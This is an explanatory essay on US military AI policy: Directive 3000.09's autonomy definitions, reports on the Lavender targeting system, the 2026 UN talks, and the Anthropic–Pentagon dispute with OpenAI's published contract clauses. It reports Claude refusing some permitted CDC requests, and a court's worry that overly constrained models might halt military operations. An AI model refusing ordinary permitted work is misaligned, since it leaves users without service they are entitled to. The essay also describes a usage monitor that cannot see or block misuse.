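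The US definition is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Because the definition depends on what a weapon does, it covers some fairly old technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from the summer of 2026, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars by the early 1990s and that arguably meets the definition.

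The table applies each definition to four weapons.

| Weapon | Britain, 2011 and 2017 | China, 2018 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator chose | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
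| A machine that learns, kills whomever it meets and can't be stopped | Autonomous only if it understands intent | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The American definition is the most useful of the three because it applies to weapons that exist. The directive requires a special review for some of the weapons it calls autonomous and requires all of them to leave room for human judgment, but it does not forbid them. How much it limits them in practice therefore depends mostly on the human judgment requirement.

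### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

In 2012 the Pentagon required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Its phrase spread quickly among campaigners and governments at the UN talks, but the United States kept its own wording. The Pentagon therefore did not weaken a standard it had accepted, because its phrase came first and nobody had agreed on Article 36's.

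Article 36 chose "meaningful" partly because the word was broad. The group wanted to rule out control in name only. In its view, someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the weapon. It later listed what control would require, including predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to make a judgment and intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result.

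Article 36 asked for control over each attack, whereas the directive calls for judgment over "the use of force", which a commander might exercise only once, when launching a weapon that then makes several attacks. "Control" also suggests that a person can still change what happens, but a person can exercise "judgment" entirely in advance. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels" implies that the right amount of judgment varies and may sometimes be very small.

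The United States reasonably replies that control does not guarantee good judgment. A soldier who aims a rifle has complete control over it and can still shoot the wrong person, while a well-tested guided missile may carry out a commander's intentions more accurately than a bomb dropped by hand. If the aim is for weapons to hit what people intended, constant control is only one way to achieve it.

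Other governments have combined the phrases. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, a British defence publication of November 2024 uses "appropriate human oversight", while wider British policy promises meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has thus adopted the campaigners' phrase but explained it with the American adjective, "appropriate". NATO's principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN talks.

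### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's requirements go beyond its most famous phrase. Weapons must be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Operators need training, and the controls must show them clearly what the weapon is doing and how to switch it off. Military lawyers must review each weapon's legality.

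Autonomous weapons normally also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon that differs substantially from an approved one, for instance because it has new algorithms or new targets, needs a fresh review.

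Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

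The two exemptions for supervised defensive weapons sensibly apply only when the weapon fires at equipment, so a gun that selected people as targets would still need the review. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is much wider, so a programme manager has good reason to prefer that label.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the senior reviewers asks. The directive does not specify what makes a need urgent or how long a waiver lasts. The law of armed conflict and the general rule about human judgment still apply under a waiver. But without the review, perhaps nobody outside the programme will have checked whether the weapon meets that rule.

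Everyone who interprets the directive works for the department it constrains. A working group made up entirely of federal employees and service members advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. The department must document a decision that a weapon is exempt, but the directive doesn't require it to publish the decision. The deputy secretary, who can waive the review, also approved the directive's current text.

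Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by "a human operator", while the 2023 definition says only "an operator". Software still can't act as the operator, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". But that protection now depends on a separate glossary entry, so a contract that copies the definition should include the entry too.

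The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further human input, and its review exists so that officials can approve such weapons. A general might choose the area, the time limit and the kind of target, then launch a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets for an hour. The weapon would comply with the directive if the reviewers considered this an appropriate level of judgment for the mission. People often assume that the directive requires a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves every attack. It uses neither that phrase nor "human on the loop", which means that a person watches the weapon attack by itself and can stop it.

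According to Just Security, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. Just Security knows of no report to the contrary, but notes that the department has never said this directly. The claim may be right about current practice, but nothing in the text would stop the department from approving such a weapon at any time.

The directive's effect also depends on whether the department follows it. It requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. A congressional watchdog was able to examine the department's practice from outside. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the watchdog reported in October 2026 that, by officials' own account, Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI don't always closely follow the department's AI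 guidelines.

### The tanks that scatter

The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose a single target or a "specific target group". Under the directive, this must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as one model of tank.

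Just Security tests the definition with a hypothetical attack. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. At launch the attack looks semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen a particular formation. But when the drones arrive, the tanks have split up and taken cover. The question is whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one.

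A lawyer for the brigade could say yes, because the commander selected those tanks and they remain the same tanks wherever they drive. The directive lets semi-autonomous weapons find, track and identify potential targets by themselves, as long as an operator decides which targets or groups they attack. On this reading, the drones are only carrying out a person's decision.

The opposing argument is that the commander selected a formation, and the formation no longer exists. If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour across open country, each could be up to 10 kilometres away twenty minutes after the sighting, and the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. Other tanks of the same model may be in that area, perhaps with crews trying to surrender. Unless the drones can tell the original tanks from the rest, they are in practice searching for a model of tank, which the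 directive says is not a specific target group. They would then be selecting targets themselves, and the brigade would be using them as autonomous weapons.

The first reading seems better when the drones have followed each tank continuously since the formation broke up, and the second when they have lost track of the tanks. The rule about completing attacks within the intended time and area also helps, because a swarm that can't do so must stop or ask for instructions. But the drones may be unable to ask if an enemy is jamming the radio link, and the commander can avoid the requirement by stating a broad intention at the start. If the order was always to "destroy the armour in this valley", attacking the tanks after they scatter is consistent with it. A semi-autonomous weapon could not properly carry out that order, because it describes a class of targets, but someone would have to notice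 that the order was too broad.

The label matters because only the autonomous version needs senior approval. The directive requires commanders to get that approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. In combat, though, a brigade has to decide within minutes which category its drones are in, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that they are still exempt so that it can keep using them.

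Real weapons raise similar questions. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their flight and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, even without a radio link. That case is easier than the tanks because parked aircraft don't scatter. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as one that an operator supervises, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must approve each attack. The same drone could therefore fit either category, depending on how the military sets it up. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer disputes that the weapon was autonomous, and wreckage alone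 might not be enough to resolve the dispute.

### Twenty seconds for each target

A person can approve every attack and still exercise very little judgment. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One source described himself as a "stamp of approval", and according to the report, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

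An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and took no breaks could approve 180 an hour. If the reported error rate applied evenly and the officer caught none of the mistakes, about 18 of those approvals would be of people the system had misidentified. One officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks.

These figures show how little time the process would need. Nobody alleges that an officer kept up that pace, and the source who gave the 20-second figure said he handled dozens of targets a day. The 20 seconds may also leave out work others did before or after the approval, such as finding the person or estimating how many civilians a strike would kill. Even so, it is hard to see what an officer could learn in 20 seconds about a stranger's role in an armed group beyond what is already on the screen.

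The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Officers in a hurry can skip an examination that the rules require, so the denial and the account disagree more about what people did than about the rules. Outsiders can't check either version without the army's records.

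A rule that only required a person to approve each target would be satisfied whether that person spent 20 seconds or two hours. Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control", comes closer to addressing the problem, because the group had in mind a person who just presses a button, but a government could still maintain that a brief check was meaningful. A critic would find it even harder to object to a brief check using the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", since 20 seconds might be "appropriate" for an urgent target.

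The US directive would also be hard to apply to a system like the one in the account. It expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and software that recommends names to an officer doesn't fire anything. If the officer then sends an aircraft with a guided bomb, the bomb is at most semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the directive's definition is out of date. The definition is based on what a system does, but people apply it to the drone or missile and overlook the software that decides what to strike. CSIS wants the definition to include any "agent", in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It expects command software to do this soon. CSIS wants the US military to adopt autonomy faster and is not arguing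 for a ban.

CSIS is right about where the important choices are moving, but its proposal would miss the Gaza case as +972 described it, because a person intervened each time. At one point the paper goes further and says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That might include targeting software, but it could also include programs that plan fuel deliveries, and reviewers with too many systems to examine would probably start to rubber-stamp them too.

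### The 2026 review of the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI, reliable and controllable systems, and accountable commanders.

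The memorandum does not require the department to keep or drop "appropriate levels of human judgment". It mentions human oversight once, in a criticism of competitors for neglecting it. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition if someone watched it attack and corrected it afterwards. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some rules for military AI may not be public.

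The 90 days ended on 3 September. The department does not seem to have published an update by early December, when the public text was still the January 2023 version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it. Congress should know which, because a law passed in 2023 requires the department to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive. Nobody outside government can be sure what the current standard is. This uncertainty also affects any agreement that relies on department policy, as OpenAI's contract does in its weapons clause.

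Meanwhile, the department has kept expanding its use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants to choose a commander by early January and have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the review is late, the command could be buying weapons and training people before the department settles its rules.

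Congress could write a standard of human judgment into law so that the department could not change it alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a step in that direction.

### Vague words and the UN talks

The vagueness has a serious defence. In 2016 the US mission to the UN explained that its standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of human judgment depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, and few civilians are likely to be nearby, so it makes sense to let the ship's gun fire by itself. Letting a gun do the same in a city street would be reckless. A treaty that required a person to approve every shot would either forbid the ship's gun from firing by itself or need an exception for it, and drafters can't foresee every case that deserves an exception.

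This argument supports different rules for different situations, but it isn't a reason to leave the rules unwritten. The directive sets out its exemption for supervised defensive weapons in some detail, so the Pentagon evidently can describe particular contexts. It could also say which factors should raise or lower the level of human judgment, or give examples of levels that would never be appropriate.

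Diplomats have another reason to choose vague language, a practice they call "constructive ambiguity". States that would reject any precise definition of human control can all support a phrase such as "meaningful human control", and they may come closer to agreement as they keep meeting. The phrase also pressures governments to explain what they consider meaningful. But ambiguity can just as easily let them postpone the disagreement. In 2013, states began the process that led to the Geneva talks, and they still have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

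Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In 2023 the UN set a goal of a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, where most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the last few days of the conference.

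| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
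| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each change let the talks continue by removing a possible obligation on states. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text contains neither. The text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia because they had been weakening the text for months. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia. The 128 countries involved will continue talking until 2028.

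The best argument for accepting this text is that a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the armies that matter most, and a weak process at least keeps those powers negotiating. But it also lets them veto whatever comes out of it. States that want binding rules could write them elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

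## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over "all lawful uses"

US law sets few limits on purchased data, and Directive 3000.09 leaves autonomous weapons to the judgment of the Pentagon's own officials. Anthropic tried to set stricter limits by contract, barring the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

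### The original restrictions

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

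For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the company to a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave different reasons for the two limits. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and argued that where it was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. He gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life.

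His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models were not reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. The limit on weapons was therefore closer to a temporary limit than to a strict red line like the one on surveillance.

### The demand and the January memorandum

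In the autumn of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that made the demand standard. In a section with the phrases "Utopian Idealism" (out) and "Hard-Nosed Realism" (in) in its heading, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. After that, Pentagon negotiators could hardly accept Anthropic's two limits without making an exception to the Secretary's rule.

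An "all lawful uses" clause excludes only uses that were already forbidden. It lets whoever decides what is lawful determine what the contract permits, and in national security that is usually the executive branch's own lawyers, at least at first. The phone-records programme, for example, ran for years on their reading of "relevant". The contract also permits more if Congress permits something new or the government adopts a more permissive legal opinion.

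### What is known about the drafts

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanging emails and draft contract language with him from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Lin's order confirms that the drafts existed but does not quote the disputed clauses, so most of what the public knows about their wording comes from the press and the parties' statements.

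Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and, according to a description the government did not dispute, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

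Anthropic refused on 26 February. The company said publicly that the latest draft was framed as a compromise but came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. This was one side's description of a text that the public could not read.

The Atlantic, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Pentagon had offered to promise not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but had qualified the promises with phrases such as "as appropriate". On the morning of 27 February, the Pentagon reportedly agreed to remove those words. That afternoon, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans, and the talks broke down. Other press accounts, also citing unnamed sources, described this as data that companies sell.

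If the report is right, the qualifier "as appropriate" would have let the military decide when its promise not to conduct mass surveillance applied. Removing the phrase would have improved the text, but the two sides would still have disagreed about what "mass surveillance" covered. The Pentagon could have signed an unqualified ban and then analysed location records for millions of phones, on the grounds that lawfully buying and studying data is not surveillance.

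The account fits what Amodei wrote the day before the talks broke down, when he used purchased data as his main example. This is weak confirmation, since people close to Anthropic may have been the source for both. The court record also makes it less clear that the break was final. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

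### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not a software company, should decide how the military fights, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Many people who distrust Hegseth could accept the principle, since Anthropic is not elected and a military that relied on several AI companies might have to follow several sets of rules stricter than the law.

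Michael argued that the restrictions could also cost lives in an emergency. The Washington Post reported that he had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to an unnamed defence official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said that its proposed terms allowed missile defence. Michael said in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time to get an exception to a red line.

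In interviews, Michael also described a swarm of drones attacking a base too quickly for a person to approve each shot. He said that Anthropic would offer an exception whenever he raised an example like this, but that he could not predict every use the military would need in the years ahead.

This is a good objection to a short, general ban. If every difficult case needs an exception, the company's staff become part of the chain of command. But the two scenarios are easy to write into a contract in advance. The Pentagon's own directive exempts base defence, and a contract could do the same without requiring a phone call.

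The Pentagon also said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. On this view, Anthropic was asking it to promise what the law already required. If so, the promise would have added little to the Pentagon's obligations, which makes its refusal harder to explain. It may have objected on principle to a supplier restating the law, or worried that a court would read the contract more broadly than the statute. But the two sides also seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance". The agencies consider it lawful to analyse purchased records, so if mass surveillance is illegal by definition, this analysis doesn't count, even though it was the main thing Amodei wanted to stop.

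In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, put the Pentagon's position more carefully. He thinks that a company may criticise the government or refuse to work for it, but that a supplier that missions depend on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, and filed a brief on the government's side.

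That uncertainty is a real drawback, though Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's limits applied only to the military's use of Claude, so the company could not stop the military from carrying out an operation with a competitor's model.

### How precise were Anthropic's terms?

Wittes's criticism of the phrase "mass surveillance", which has no special meaning in US surveillance law, also applies to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's wording of both limits also varied. The usage policy, as the court describes it, banned "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", while Amodei's February statement referred to "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons".

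These phrases cover different things. A ban on surveillance of Americans covers an American living in Paris, but a ban on domestic surveillance perhaps does not. The domestic ban does cover a French student in Boston, whom the ban on surveillance of Americans might leave out. "Warfare" could include software that plans strikes, while "weapons" might not.

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. The word "entirely" makes this definition narrow. If an officer spent 20 seconds approving each name on a list Claude had produced, a human would still be in the loop. Anthropic might well have objected to that use, but its public definition would not have supported the objection.

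Public statements are shorter than contracts, and the drafts may have been more exact. Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed safeguards on 15 January. Anthropic was also specific about purchased data, and the talks reportedly failed over that issue. Vague wording might have produced a signed agreement, with each side keeping its own idea of what "mass surveillance" meant.

### A policy that Anthropic could neither see nor enforce

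The Pentagon's fear of a veto led Anthropic to explain in court how little control it had. Michael had written in a memorandum of 2 March that the company might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a sworn declaration that this was impossible. Anthropic gives each model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it before use. After that, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model, or read the military's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

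The government did not contest this, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. This was strong evidence against the charge of sabotage, but it also showed that the red lines had always been weak. Anthropic could write the terms and object to a violation, but it had no reliable way to detect one. If an agency had used Claude to profile a million Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak, a contractor or the agency itself.

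An Anthropic executive, whom the court record does not name, raised a question with a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Amodei then confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael still listed the episode in his memorandum as one of the things that had made the company a greater risk, although a supplier that can't see how its product is used has to ask.

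Apart from the contract, Anthropic trains its models to follow certain principles, and this training can lead a model to refuse a request without anyone at the company being involved. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. So although Anthropic could not intervene in an operation, its earlier training choices might still affect one.

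### The supply-chain-risk designations

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline. Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and said no business working with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal decisions followed on 3 March, under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky technology from its systems. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

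The Pentagon was now itself relying on a broad reading of a limit. Congress had allowed these exclusions only for a "supply chain risk", a term it had defined. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto", which "triggers the legal definition". Agencies had applied their readings of surveillance limits in secret, but this reading was public within weeks and harmed a company that could afford to sue.

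Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objected to a label that also kept Claude out of other companies' military work.

In the early rulings, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

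### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The 2010 law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as covering hidden attacks, not open insistence on contract terms. If such insistence were enough, the definition would not limit the Secretary.

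Lin also found that the government changed its reasons after Anthropic presented evidence. It stopped arguing that the company could interfere with a model in use and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that many technology suppliers could do that, and that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon did not trust it, which the government attributed largely to the company's questions and public criticism.

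Lin therefore held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, and that it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Congress had also required an explanation of why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth never gave one.

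Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still stop using Claude, end its contracts by lawful means, and buy from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The majority thought that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained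 models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

The table compares the two rulings.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk, under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data, and "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert" |
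| Whether Anthropic qualified | No | The Pentagon could reasonably conclude that it did |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Required before the decision | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. A court can more easily apply "any person" than "an adversary" to an American company that means no harm, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". But both definitions also refer to sabotage and to acting "maliciously", which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's records pointed to a narrower purpose.

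The majority's practical worry is stronger than its reading of the statute. A commander needs to know whether a tool will work, and no one can fully predict what a language model will refuse. But every company's models are unpredictable in this way, as the government conceded in California. This unpredictability justifies careful testing, and perhaps a different supplier, more clearly than it justifies treating a contract dispute as a threat of sabotage.

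Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. When the court heard the case in May, she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The ruling matters for other companies that want to limit how the military uses their products. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, warns that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors face more uncertainty. A company that refuses a term may now lose the business it gets from its customers' military work, as well as its own contract.

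### What the courts left undecided

Neither court decided what "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare" means, whether analysing purchased data would break the first limit, or how far "all lawful uses" extends. In March, Lin had declined to address these questions. The Cato Institute quotes her as writing that they were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation", and argues that Congress should answer them.

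The D.C. Circuit came closest when it discussed the overseas operation. But it relied on the Pentagon having been left uncertain, and did not need to settle whether the contract allowed the use. Under that approach, unclear limits can hurt the company that wrote them, because it may be unable to prove a violation and the government can cite the lack of clarity as a reason to exclude it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had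 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A rehearing could remove the second designation, but the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" in its next contract.

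## The published terms of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

On 27 February 2026, hours after Anthropic's talks failed, OpenAI reached a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It announced much the same limits that Anthropic had refused to drop. The contract clauses it then published are narrower than the limits it announced, and most forbid only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids.

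OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces two paragraphs of the February text and two sentences that the parties agreed to on 2 March, after a backlash from users and employees. The full contract is not public, so an unseen definition or clause on remedies could change the effect of the published words. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment dated 27 February that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

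### From red line to clause

The table sets each of OpenAI's three announced red lines beside the closest published clause.

| Announced red line | February text | March addition |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals |
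| No directing of autonomous weapons systems | The system will not "independently direct" them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | None |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | The system will not "assume other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | None |

The red lines have no exceptions, but the clauses on weapons and high-stakes decisions apply only where another rule already requires human involvement. OpenAI did not name a rule that would stop the Pentagon from letting a model score citizens, so the clause on high-stakes decisions may not cover the company's own example. The March sentence is broader than the red line in one respect. It leaves out the word "mass", so using the system to spy on a single American would also break it.

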